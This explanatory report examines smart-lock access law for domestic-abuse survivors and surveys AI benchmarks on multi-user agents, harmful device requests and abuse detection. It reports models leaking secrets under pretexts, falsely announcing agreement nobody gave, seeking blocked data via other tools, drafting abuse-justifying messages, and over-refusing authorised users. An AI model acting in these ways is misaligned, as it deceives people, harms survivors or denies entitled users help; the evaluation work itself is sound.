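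### Three people who might file a request

SB 50 most helps a woman whose restraining order excludes her husband from the house. The order proves the abuse and may also prove that she controls the lock, but the law leaves unclear whether any protective order is enough to prove control or only one that gives her exclusive control of the device. She would be safest asking the judge to name the lock, the hub and their accounts in the order, since California judges can decide who has temporary use of a couple's property. If she then asks the company on a Friday evening to cut off her husband's access, it has until Tuesday to do so. He could open the door from his phone until then, so she may need to disconnect or replace the lock.

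A woman who still lives with her abuser will probably fail at the second proof. Her counsellor can sign an affidavit about the abuse, but she can hardly show exclusive possession of a lock that her husband uses every day. If the company removed him anyway, he would find out when he tried to get in, while she was inside. She probably needs something less drastic, such as a code that he cannot delete or a log that he cannot read, but SB 50 provides neither. It lets her end another person's access but not restore her own, so it would not directly help a woman who comes home to find that her code no longer works.

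The third woman's partner has moved out, but no court has been involved. He bought the lock, the account is in his name, and both of them are on the lease. A police report can prove the abuse, but she has no proof of exclusive possession. The survivor whose doorbell was still linked to her former partner's Ring account was in a similar position. SB 50 would stop Amazon from requiring his approval, but she would still have to prove that the doorbell was hers alone. A company can accept any suitable document, so a lease in her sole name might be enough, but a joint lease suggests that possession is shared.

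The second proof, of exclusive possession, is worth keeping because the first requires only an allegation, which an abuser can make too. The man in the opening example could tell the police that his wife hit him, then send their report to the lock's maker with a request to remove her access. The company could not ask for her approval, and if it believed him, it could not tell her what it had done. Her main protection would then be the requirement to prove exclusive possession, which works only if the company understands that a deed in his name alone doesn't prove it when she lives there too.

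### Resets by whoever is at the door

Only someone at the house can use a reset that requires physical proximity, so a woman at home can remove the man at the hotel without his password or consent. No company has to judge between them, and she may not have to wait two days. For a survivor whose abuser has left, this is often a better remedy than the formal request, provided the instructions are easy to find.

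But anyone who can reach the reset button can use it, whatever their reason. A husband who lives in the home can press it, register himself as the new owner and leave his wife without a code. A former partner who comes to collect his clothes could do the same in a few minutes while the woman who lives there is in another room. If both partners still live in the home, each can undo the other's reset, which gives the advantage to whoever is more willing to frighten the other away from the door.

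SB 50 does not define physical proximity. Someone must be inside the house to press a reset button under the lock's inside cover. A Bluetooth reset might work from the doorstep, which would let a violent man erase the lock from outside and pair it with his own phone. Manufacturers can prevent this by requiring access to the inside face of the lock and leaving the bolt where it is during a reset. A woman locked out of her home could not use such a reset, but one that worked from outside would help intruders more often than it helped her.

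Resets can also destroy evidence. If the lock stores its own log, a full reset erases the record of the husband opening the door at 3 a.m., so a survivor should copy the log first if she can see it. A reset may also fail to erase every record or end his access, because the lock and its maker's cloud may store different records, and he may still have a physical key.

SB 50 forbids a company that handles a device protection request from telling the perpetrator that his access has ended. Slupska and Tanczer proposed sending an automatic message to every user after a reset, but SB 50 does not clearly address that message when somebody resets the device without filing a request.

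### Phone lines, cars and warrants

SB 50 is modelled on the federal Safe Connections Act of 2022, which covers mobile phones. Within two business days of a survivor's request, a phone company must separate her line, and the lines of people in her care, from a contract shared with an abuser. This is easier to do fairly than removing someone from a lock, because both people still have a phone line afterwards. A front door can't be divided, so SB 50 has to address who is entitled to the whole device.

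The two laws may also leave a gap. SB 50 exempts any "entity" subject to the Safe Connections Act, without limiting the exemption to phone services. A mobile company that also sells home security might argue that its locks are exempt, even though the Safe Connections Act does not cover locks.

California's law for cars, SB 1394, may offer a better model for doors. Since July 2025, carmakers have had to provide a process for ending another person's access to a car's connected services. From January 2028, they must also let a driver turn off remote access to the car's location immediately, from inside the car and without a password. The car must show the people inside when someone outside has used the connected service or viewed the car's location.

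The immediate control goes back to a criticism of SB 1000, Ashby's earlier bill covering both cars and home devices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports in *SB 1000* the objection that two business days was too long a wait for a survivor who needed her car to escape. The committee proposed a manual control inside the vehicle. SB 1000 failed, and Ashby joined the sponsors of SB 1394.

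A comparable control on a lock would turn off remote commands and remote viewing of the log, but leave everyone's door codes working. An abuser could use it too, but he would gain much less than from a factory reset, because his wife could still get in with her code. A light on the inside of the door could show that someone was reading the log remotely. SB 50 requires neither feature.

A 2026 New Jersey law gives social media companies 72 hours, and other providers five business days, to answer warrants in domestic violence and stalking investigations, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *New NJ law sets deadlines for tech firms on domestic violence warrants* (2026). Faster answers could help the police establish which account opened a door, but they would not stop that account from opening it again.

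In a smaller change, SB 50 also amended California's Family Code to confirm that a person can disturb a partner's peace through a connected device. Disturbing a partner's peace is a ground for a restraining order. In 2018, a lawyer had told the *New York Times* that changing the temperature in a former partner's house might not breach a no-contact order. The code also lists unreasonable monitoring of someone's movements as an example of coercive control, and a husband's use of a door log to track his wife fits that description well.

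### Landlords, lock changes and unpaid rent

A tenant in California may get faster help from her landlord than from the company that made the lock. The California Legislature's *Victims of abuse or violence* (SB 1051, 2024) requires a landlord to change the locks at the landlord's expense within 24 hours of a victim's written request and proof. If the landlord doesn't, the tenant can change them herself and recover the cost. The law also forbids landlords from rejecting a prospective tenant because she once asked for a lock change.

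The proof a victim needs depends on whether the abuser is a tenant of the same home. If he is not, her own signed statement can be enough. If he is, she needs a court order from the past 180 days that excludes him. He still owes rent under the lease, which gives her some protection if he stops paying to punish her. But WomensLaw's *Who can get their locks changed under this law?* states that the other tenants remain liable too.

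| | Device protection request | Lock change, abuser not a tenant | Lock change, abuser a tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The company managing the account | The landlord | The landlord |
| Proof of abuse | Official record or professional's affidavit | Tenant's signed statement can be enough | Court order |
| Proof of the right to exclude | Exclusive possession or control of the device | None beyond her tenancy | The same court order, if it excludes him from the home |
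| Time limit | Two business days | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The lighter proof requirement makes sense when the accused is a former boyfriend who has kept a key. It is riskier when the accused lives in the flat but isn't on the lease. An abusive man who is the only tenant could sign a statement that his girlfriend attacked him and ask for new locks. If she counts as a subtenant, he needs a court order. But a building manager with a 24-hour deadline may not know that, and an assistant that checked only the list of tenants would send the locksmith.

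SB 1051 was written for locks with keys. It requires the landlord to change "any exterior lock" and give the tenant a key. For a connected lock, new codes might achieve the same result, but only if the landlord also removes the abuser from every account that can create codes. If the abuser owns the account, he can open the app and create another code for himself.

Landlords have much less legal freedom to exclude tenants. Shelter's *What is illegal eviction?* says a private landlord in England, or anyone acting for one, commits an illegal eviction by changing the locks while a tenant is out, which is a criminal offence. Shelter's *Eviction of excluded occupiers* explains that landlords can remove most occupiers only by getting a possession order and having it enforced. In California, section 789.3 of the Civil Code forbids landlords to force tenants out by changing the locks or using any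 similar method or device. Tenants can claim their losses plus up to $100 for each day the violation continues.

Unpaid rent does not remove these protections. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to "suspend access for everyone more than 14 days behind", and the software turns off their fobs for the main door. The tenants can't get home, which is what the rules on lock-outs exist to prevent, even though nobody has touched a lock. The landlord would very likely still be responsible, even though software carried out the instruction. Suspending access to a gym might be lawful, depending on the lease, so the assistant would need to know which doors lead to people's homes.

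An automatic rule that locks tenants out over unpaid rent can also become part of domestic abuse. If a man who controls the couple's money stops paying, the rule disables his partner's fob as well as his own, over a debt she may not have known about. He may have somewhere else to sleep, and the manager who wrote the rule may not find out about the lockout until the partner calls.

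## Laboratory tests of AI agents with several users

Several people can have a legal right to use the same front door, but the language models inside access agents learn mostly from conversations with a single user. Researchers have begun to test what models do when several people want different things, though so far mostly in fictional offices. Other tests cover harmful requests and everyday smart-home tasks.

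### Why several users are harder than one

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to how developers train models. A training conversation has one slot for the user. When two people speak, software usually puts both messages into that slot with names attached, so the model has to work out from the text who wants what. Developers then train the model with a reward, a single score for how good each answer is, which cannot record that an answer suits the man in the hotel and harms the woman at the shops.

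Economists call the person an agent acts for the principal. With one principal, the agent picks whichever action that person values most. For several principals, Yang and colleagues multiply an action's value to each person by a weight and add up the results. With two people, the total *V* is:

$$V(a) = w_1 U_1(a) + w_2 U_2(a)$$

*a* is an action, such as deleting a door code. Each *U* measures how well the action serves one person, given that person's private circumstances and authority, and each *w* is how much that person counts. The agent picks the action with the highest total from those permitted by a policy and the information everyone shares. One kind of policy rule sets whose instruction takes priority in a conflict, and the other sets who may learn what.

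Suppose deleting the woman's code is worth 1 to the man and −10 to her. With equal weights, the total is −9, so the agent should leave the code alone. If only the man counts because he owns the account, her weight is zero, the total is 1, and the agent deletes the code. The arithmetic is easy once somebody has chosen the weights and the policy. Yang and colleagues chose both in advance for every test, and left to later work the harder problem of weights that vary from task to task.

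### Conflicting orders in an office

The Muses-Bench benchmark tested 26 models on three kinds of task. In the first, between two and ten employees send instructions at the same time. For example, a chief executive might tell the assistant to halt work on a new product while an engineer tells it to continue. Each employee has a stated level of authority, and the assistant should follow the one with the higher level. The researchers scored whether each model picked the right instructions. In a separate set of scenarios, they scored whether it carried out the instructions, using simple checks such as a word limit.

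The best models at selection were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 97.3 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which both scored 96.9. But nearly every model carried out instructions less accurately when the instructions conflicted than when they agreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.86 to 0.62, GPT-5.6-Sol from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, from 94.2% to 91.2%.

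Disagreement may not be the whole cause. Yang and colleagues also tested four of the models with only the top-ranking person's request. Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points and GPT-4o-mini by about six, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored seven points lower. For those last two, the conflict scenarios may have contained harder tasks.

In another variation, which matters more for homes, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models that authority followed from who owned the task. Three of the four models coped, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on the titles. The labels in a lock's software could mislead a model in the same way. A model that sees "owner" beside the man's name and "guest" beside the woman's might give more weight to what he says, even if it is told in its instructions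 that both of them live there.

### Keeping one person's information from another

The second task is closer to the problem of the entry log. The assistant guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people allowed to see it. Another AI model plays other people who try to obtain it in up to ten rounds. In some versions they falsely claim to have permission, plead urgency or pretend to be someone else. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who got nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised people who got what they asked for.

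| Model | Privacy | Serving authorised users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked information, but it failed about two in five people who were entitled to an answer. An assistant like that would keep a controlling partner from learning when a woman went out, but it might also refuse to tell a survivor whether her former husband's code still works. Judged on privacy alone, it would rank near the top. GLM-5.3 did well at both protecting privacy and answering people entitled to the information, so a model does not have to trade one for the other, at least on this test.

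The models also protected privacy less well as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 0.97 to 0.82 by the fifth round and then stayed there. In a more detailed analysis of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had leaked something in 36% of conversations by its last reply, while GPT-5.2 never did. The decline was usually steepest in the first six rounds. Ten rounds are too few to show how well a model would protect privacy from a man who lives with the assistant and can keep asking for months.

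In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request, but when the person returned with a pretext, it revealed a secret session number from the vault while still insisting that direct access to the vault was prohibited. A home assistant could similarly refuse access to an entry log and then reveal what the log contains.

Yang and colleagues then reran the conversations with only one person speaking. All four models they tried served authorised users better this way, with GPT-5.2 improving by 39 points. Apparently, GPT-5.2 had been refusing authorised users because unauthorised people were present. But it also leaked information in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker, and in none when legitimate users were there too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, losing about three times as much privacy when others were present as when it was alone with the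 same attacker. A good score in one situation is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a home assistant has to deal with both, since a couple may argue in front of it in the evening and one of them may question it alone the next morning.

### Agreement that nobody gave

In the third task, the hardest of the three, the assistant arranges a meeting for people with different calendars, some of whom mention a constraint only when asked. GLM-5.3 found a valid time in 80.1% of cases, and GPT-5.6-Sol in 68.5%. When a single organiser answered from everyone's calendars, four models' success rates rose by 15 to 32 points, so much of the difficulty came from keeping track of separate people. The absolute success rates are less reliable, because they fell by as much as 28 points when a weaker model played the participants.

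Llama-3-70B announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10.30 although one participant had ruled out that time because of critical maintenance work. Its message to him stated that the time suited him. Slupska and Tanczer propose that every user should approve fundamental changes to a shared lock. If a model collected the approvals, it could make the same mistake, and a woman could lose her code while the record wrongly showed that she had agreed.

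### A check outside the model

Yang and colleagues also tried taking the decision about rank away from the model. An external filter, which they call an oracle gate, passed the model only the requests from the highest-ranking people. In tests on two models, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose clearly, from 49.5% to 64.8%, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 60.3% to 55.2%, although that drop could be due to chance. Filtering simplifies the choice, but it can also remove context that the model needs.

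Written rules gave equally mixed results. When the researchers added a verified list of each user's rank and a procedure for settling conflicts, Qwen3-30B gained about seven points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about six. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini showed no reliable change.

The oracle gate acts on the model's input. A policy gate is fixed code outside the model that checks each action the model proposes against rules before the action happens. The trial therefore gives little evidence about whether a policy gate would work on a lock. A rule such as "never delete a resident's only way in" could stop a wrong deletion even if the model had reasoned badly, provided the code had a record of who the residents were.

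That condition is much easier to meet in an office than in a home. Every scenario in Muses-Bench that involves rank takes place at work, where authority runs from 1 for an intern to 10 for the top executives. The access tests don't use rank, but they supply a correct list of authorised people. A couple has no formal ranks and no such list. Usually the software can only rank them as account owner and guest. A filter that kept only the highest-ranking person's requests would keep the man's order to delete the code and discard the woman's message that she is on her way home.

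Yang and colleagues warn against copying their hierarchy into real products. They say authority should come from an explicit policy based on factors such as ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest decisions. Even such a policy would leave a dispute in the opening example, because the man owns the account, but the woman may have an equal right to live in the home and has never consented to his managing her access.

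### Loyalty to one side

Some developers want an agent that takes one person's side. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested agents that represent one person in dealings with another, such as a car seller's assistant talking to a buyer. An agent can fail their benchmark, PrincipalBench, by revealing a secret, giving in to pressure, or refusing reasonable requests from the person it represents. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers.

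Nine of the 13 models failed in at most 19.5% of trials, and one fell between them and the three worst. Those three, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54% to 75%, mostly because they refused to do things they should have done. A prompt with seven rules about loyalty did not help them, and often made them refuse more. Li and Shi also found that the methods they tried for reducing leaks tended to increase refusals, and vice versa. They argue that this trade-off is built into the problem, but most of their evidence comes from retraining small models. GLM-5.3's results on Muses-Bench give some reason to doubt the claim, although that test was different.

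The loyalty prompt tells the agent to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims it cannot verify and whose urgency is a negotiating tactic. This is sensible in a car sale, when a buyer says he has two more cars to see that afternoon. At a front door, the other party may be a wife saying that she lives there and that it is freezing. If her husband holds the account, a perfectly loyal agent would ignore her, and PrincipalBench would count that as a success if he had told it to ignore her.

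The loyalty prompt made the agent mistake its own principal for the adversary in nine of 12 trials designed to provoke that error. The number fell to three when software labeled each message with its speaker. A household assistant would also benefit from reliable labels, because it wouldn't have to guess from a voice or a turn of phrase which resident is speaking. The label would only identify the resident, though, and the assistant would still need to know whether she has a right to come in.

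### Harmful requests and the start of a session

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked earlier language models to judge instructions for robots. The models accepted some dangerous or unlawful instructions, including taking away people's mobility aids. Losing a mobility aid can confine a person who cannot walk unaided, even if the doors are unlocked. The study is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of model behavior, but it identified a kind of confinement that no rule about locks would cover.

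*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) introduces a newer benchmark, Safety Over Depth for Agents (SODA), which includes a door. SODA has 400 harmful requests spread evenly over 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account, a hospital's records and a smart home. Before each harmful request, the agent completed between zero and 20 ordinary tasks in the same session. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether the agent had carried out the harmful request or tried to.

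All seven models were least safe when the harmful request came first. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Model | Harmful request comes first | After 5 ordinary tasks | After 20 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.6 | 53.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.1 | 57.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 53.1 | 62.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.1 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
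| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9 | 90.0 | 91.8 |

The ordinary tasks had nothing to do with safety, so Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the earlier conversation to find out why they helped. When they kept the ordinary requests but swapped the agent's replies for random text, most of the improvement remained, and in several models it grew. They hypothesize that a run of routine requests puts the model into the role of a careful agent. In some of these variations, however, the models may have done less harm simply because they had stopped using their tools. Several models became much worse at using tools for legitimate work after a history of fake replies, while their ability to use them stayed about the same after real tasks.

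This pattern is a poor fit for home assistants, because someone who comes in angry and tells the speaker to delete a code has probably not just given it 20 other tasks. If each spoken command opens a new session, the figures in the first column apply. A manufacturer could start every session with a few routine tasks, as the researchers recommend, or add a safety instruction. The instruction raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of safe responses to a first request from 23.6% to 60.6%, but a gap between first and later requests remained in most models. Retraining one small model to refuse harmful requests raised its score on first requests from 44.1% to 91.4%, but its accuracy on a test of ordinary multi-step tasks fell from 64% to 17%, so a home assistant retrained this way could fail to unlock the door for anyone.

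In the best result, Gemma 4 26B still failed on about 8% of harmful requests after 20 ordinary tasks. If a man kept rephrasing a refused request and each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about a third of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and earlier ones might make a model more likely to refuse or more likely to comply. SODA scores one harmful request at a time, so it doesn't measure this effect.

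The smart home in SODA has tools for listing devices, changing their settings, scheduling them, viewing a camera and unlocking a door. Its harmful requests include using leftover access to harass a former partner, pressuring a tenant over rent, interfering with a neighbour's devices, disturbing a guest and disabling carbon monoxide detectors. The first two closely match cases from survivors' accounts and housing law. But Sun and colleagues combine all 16 settings in their published rates, so a model with an overall rate of 91.8% could do much better or worse in the smart home.

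SODA's list of tools has the same bias as Alexa's PIN rule. It includes a command to unlock a door, but no dedicated command to lock one and no tool for removing a person's code. The man's request in the opening example would therefore be hard to test in SODA without adding tools. None of SODA's smart-home threats involves one resident shutting out another.

Requests also differ in how openly harmful they are. On AgentHarm, a separate set of explicitly harmful tasks, the seven models responded safely 74% to 88% of the time after 20 ordinary tasks. On Agent-SafetyBench, where the harm is often implicit or borderline, the range was 39% to 59%. A different, stricter judge scored Agent-SafetyBench, so the two ranges are not directly comparable. The request "delete her code" belongs with the implicit or borderline tasks, since nothing in its wording is harmful.

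All seven models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Sun and colleagues left out commercial models because testing them would have cost too much, because they needed to examine the models' internal workings, and because many commercial services have separate filters that block harmful requests. The last reason makes sense for a study of models. For a household, though, the filter is part of the product, and a survivor is protected whichever component stops her husband. The rates in the table may be too pessimistic for a commercial assistant with good filters, but they don't show whether its filters would recognise an order about a door.

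### What smart-home tests count as success

Tests made for smart homes mostly measure competence. *SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The tasks range from setting a water heater to remembering a user's bedtime preferences. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 85.2% of them.

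The weakest area was automation, the standing rules that act at a set time or when something happens. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 64% of these right when it worked through the home's tools step by step, and 70.7% when it received a full description of the home and answered in one go. Larger homes were also harder, with Qwen3.5-397B scoring 84.9% in simple homes and 57.7% in the most complex. These errors matter even in a happy household, because a model that misunderstands a rule can lock a door at the wrong time and accidentally leave someone outside.

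The simulated homes include smart locks. In one task, the assistant must lock the parents' bedroom door at 10 p.m., set the lock's defence mode and adjust the bathroom fan and light. It passes if it schedules the rule for the right time and the devices end up in the right state. It is also penalised for changing devices that the user didn't mention. The score does not depend on who gave the order, whether the parents are in the bedroom, or whether they could get out.

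*SMH-Bench* rewards a model for asking questions when a request is unclear, for example about how long to run the oven or what to do when the user says the room is too dark. A model could get full marks for clarification without ever asking whether the person it is about to lock out lives in the home, because none of the benchmark's 22 types of task covers disputes between residents.

HomeBench, an older test from 2025, is much larger. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) reports that it has 175,000 cases, which mix valid and invalid instructions for one or several devices. An instruction is valid if the home can carry it out, which requires, for instance, that the device exists. The order to delete the woman's code is therefore valid as long as the lock can delete codes. None of HomeBench's five categories covers a disagreement between the people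 giving the orders.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also wrote 50 tests of how an agent responds when something goes wrong, including power failures, lost internet connections and threats to life, all conditions in which a lock has to work. Six models matched between 33% and 49% of the expected responses on the 25 tests used for scoring, by a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary actions. Most of these models scored far higher on ordinary commands for several devices. The figures are rough because there were so few cases.

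The researchers connected their agent to a real installation of Home Assistant, leaving out all critical devices to limit the risk. When they asked it for information it had no permission to access, it couldn't reach it directly but tried to find the same information with the tools it did have. An agent that does this in a home might check the hall camera or motion sensors if the entry log were blocked. Restricting one source would then hide the woman's movements only if every other source were restricted too.

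### The missing experiment on a door

Together, these tests suggest that an access agent built on a good model will usually follow a correct list of who may do what, but may leak information under repeated questioning or refuse people who are on the list. It may be least cautious with the first request of a session. It can usually operate a lock when told to, but is less reliable when it has to write a rule for later. Each of these failures is a reason to put the most important limits in fixed code, where persistence and clever wording have no effect.

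These tests all start from a list that is taken to be correct, but people in a domestic dispute are fighting over that list. In Muses-Bench, the researchers supply it. PrincipalBench names one person whose interests come first. SODA labels harmful requests before the test begins, and the smart-home benchmarks treat any speaker as entitled to be obeyed. None of them measures what a model does when two residents have equal claims and only one is talking to it.

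The missing experiment would give an assistant the same order, "delete her code", in different households. The order might concern a wife who is at the shops, a lodger whose notice has run out or a violent former partner who moved out last month. In some versions the assistant would have the facts it needs, and in others only the account owner's word. Researchers would count the residents it wrongly shut out and the survivors it wrongly refused to help, and check what it revealed about anyone's movements. They would need to test the commercial assistants people have at home, with their filters switched on, and begin each conversation with the order.

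## Whether an AI can recognise abuse

An access agent that could tell who was abusing whom would hardly need a correct list of residents. It could refuse the man in the hotel, delete the code of a violent husband who has moved out, and stay out of an ordinary quarrel. To do this, it would have to judge whether there is abuse and who is responsible, usually after hearing only one side.

### Language models and written accounts of abuse

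In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 posts from a Reddit relationship-advice forum. They used a program to rewrite each post so that its story had four versions, one for each combination of male or female victim and male or female perpetrator. They then asked four models whether each version described intimate partner violence. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers for couples with one man and one woman.

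| Model | Woman is the victim | Man is the victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 16.2 | 12.2 |
| Grok 3 | 19.7 | 16.4 |
| Llama 4 | 31.1 | 30.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3 | 31.5 |

All four models gave fewer "yes" answers when the victim was a man and the perpetrator a woman, though the gap was under one point for Llama and Gemini. In an analysis of all four versions together, a female perpetrator lowered the odds of a "yes" for every model. Gemini's published figures for two women and for two men are identical on all ten measures, which may be a copying error.

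The disagreement between models is a bigger problem for an AI that controls a door than the gender gap is. Given the same posts about female victims, Gemini found violence about twice as often as GPT, so the two must have disagreed on at least roughly 75 posts. No experts had labelled the posts, so nobody can say which model was more accurate. A manufacturer that chose one of them for its assistant would also be choosing, perhaps without realising it, how many customers the assistant would suspect of abuse. The models were also given full accounts of a relationship, while an assistant that controls a door may have only a short command to judge from, such as "delete her code".

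Models can also recognise control and then help with it. *Same violence, different answer* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested seven models with a scripted request in nine languages. In the request, a woman says her boyfriend wants to track her phone and was upset when she refused. She asks for help writing a letter that apologises, takes all the blame and promises to comply. The study recorded whether each model wrote the letter and, separately, whether it named the boyfriend's behaviour as control, told her she was not at fault and treated the decision as hers.

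GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always declined to write the letter, in every language. The other five models declined in 70% of English replies but only 20% of Chinese ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash's refusal rate fell from 84% in English to 2% in Chinese. In 67% of the replies where these five models wrote the letter, they also described the boyfriend's behaviour as control. In one reply, Gemini 3.5 Flash called his argument manipulation, then drafted a letter agreeing to share her location. An access agent with this fault might tell the man in the hotel that deleting his partner's code looks controlling, then delete it anyway.

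In that test the woman described the pressure herself, but an access agent is more likely to hear from the person applying it. A separate audit, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), gave each of six chatbots 1,600 prompts asking for short messages in which an abuser justifies tracking, threatening or sexually harassing someone online, or abusing them with intimate images.

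| System | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% |

This is an even wider spread than Sun and colleagues found for harmful device commands. Most of the two strict systems' mistakes also involved couples. In 300 matched pairs of prompts, the researchers changed only the description of the victim, from a stranger or acquaintance to a wife, girlfriend or other partner. ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when the victim was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The pairs came mainly from the kinds of prompt that had already succeeded, so these multiples don't apply to requests in general. But the full set showed the same tendency. Of the 54 messages Claude wrote, 30 were about a spouse or live-in partner and one about a stranger. Most of the 54 concerned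 monitoring, the abuse closest to reading a door's entry log. An access agent deals mainly with people who live together, and these systems were weakest in such cases.

When the researchers put a short preamble before each prompt, citing the European Union's directive on violence against women, all six systems refused nearly everything. So the permissive systems were able to refuse, but had been treating the requests as ordinary writing tasks. A maker could add a similar preamble to a home assistant. But the audit can't show how that would affect survivors, because every prompt was harmful and a system that refused everything would have received a perfect score.

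An AI that recognises abuse also has to respond usefully. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, on questions that survivors had asked online or that earlier research had recorded or suggested. The models didn't have to work out who the victim was, because the prompts for GPT-4o and Claude identified the victim, as did most of the questions. Experts checked 268 answers against guidance from support organisations and other authoritative sources.

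They judged 86% of the answers to be inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 81%. GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 54%, and Aimee the highest, at 74%. Many answers were unsafe because they left something out, and 80 failed to warn that changing a device or account could make the abuser escalate. The models also recommended securing the Wi-Fi 19 times when it was unlikely to help, typically because the abuser lived in the home and could use the network anyway.

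GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 are old models, and current ones may well give better advice. A less dated finding is that the 114 survivors who rated how confident they would feel following the answers were no more confident in the ones experts had called perfect, though there were only 22 such answers. If that holds more widely, a survivor could not rely on her own impression to tell good advice from advice that might get her hurt.

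### Listening and watching for violence

A home assistant has microphones and sometimes cameras, so it could in principle detect signs of abuse that nobody has told it about. *Domestic Violence Detection Using Smart Microphones* (2022) describes a small device that listens for violence and emails relatives, friends or volunteers. Its best model was right 83% of the time on clips from Google's AudioSet and a collection of acted emotional speech. Accuracy on such clips can't show how many false alarms a family would get in a week.

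*Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (Sharma, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring that. The researchers used older machine-learning methods to train a phone app to recognise screaming and crying in two-second clips. The distress recordings came from the internet, television, films and student actors. At one setting, the app caught about 96% of the distress clips and raised an alarm on 1.4% of the others. Sixteen volunteers also recorded about 250 hours of their days to test how the app would perform in ordinary life.

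For an app that listens all the time, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 15 minutes of false alarms a day. Sharma and colleagues merged alarms that came close together, which left roughly one every three to four hours, or six to eight a day for each user. They proposed that friends should listen to each clip before anyone called the police. That might work for a student walking home at night, but in a home it would mean sending recordings of private life several times a day to people who might be friends with both partners.

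Commercial claims go further than the measurements. Louroe Electronics sells microphones with aggression-detection software, known mainly for its use in schools. According to The Daily Beast's *Schools’ Invasive Surveillance to Monitor Aggression Set Off by Coughing, Gilbert Gottfried*, the company claims that guards can use it to resolve a conflict before it becomes physical. ProPublica's *Methodology* describes how reporters installed the devices and tested them with live sounds and recorded clips. The software often mistook laughing, coughing, cheering and loud discussion for aggression. It often missed high-pitched shrieking and did not react to quiet anger.

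Quiet anger is the most important kind for an AI that controls doors to recognise. A man who reads the entry log each evening and asks his wife where she has been may never raise his voice, so a system that listens for shouting would classify his home as peaceful.

Wearable sensors avoid some of these problems by measuring the person who is afraid. UC3M (2026), a university in Madrid, announced progress on Bindi, a wearable that detects signs of fear in skin conductance, skin temperature and blood flow. It alerts chosen contacts, and is intended to contact the police if the wearer doesn't confirm that she is safe. The announcement reports accuracy of "around 80%", but the abstract of the underlying paper, *DeepBindi* (2026), gives 74%. The 80% is the system's F1 score, which combines the share of fearful moments it caught with the share of its alerts that were right. Both figures come from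 an existing dataset, and the team still has to run a large pilot in real conditions. Even a perfect fear detector could not identify whom the wearer feared, or distinguish fear of a person from fear caused by a horror film.

UC3M also makes the bolder claim that its researchers can detect from the tone, rhythm and intensity of a person's voice whether that person has been a victim of gender-based violence. It suggests building this into virtual assistants. Volunteers watched violent and non-violent videos in virtual reality while the team analysed their voices. The announcement gives no accuracy figure. *Machine Unlearning for Speaker-Agnostic Detection of Gender-Based Violence Condition in Speech* (Reyner-Fuentes, Rituerto-González and Peláez-Moreno, 2024), the study behind the announcement, tests for signs of past violence, which don't show whether someone is in danger now. Such a system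 might flag a woman whose previous husband beat her but who now lives safely with someone else. If a woman lives with an abuser who runs the assistant, he might see the result.

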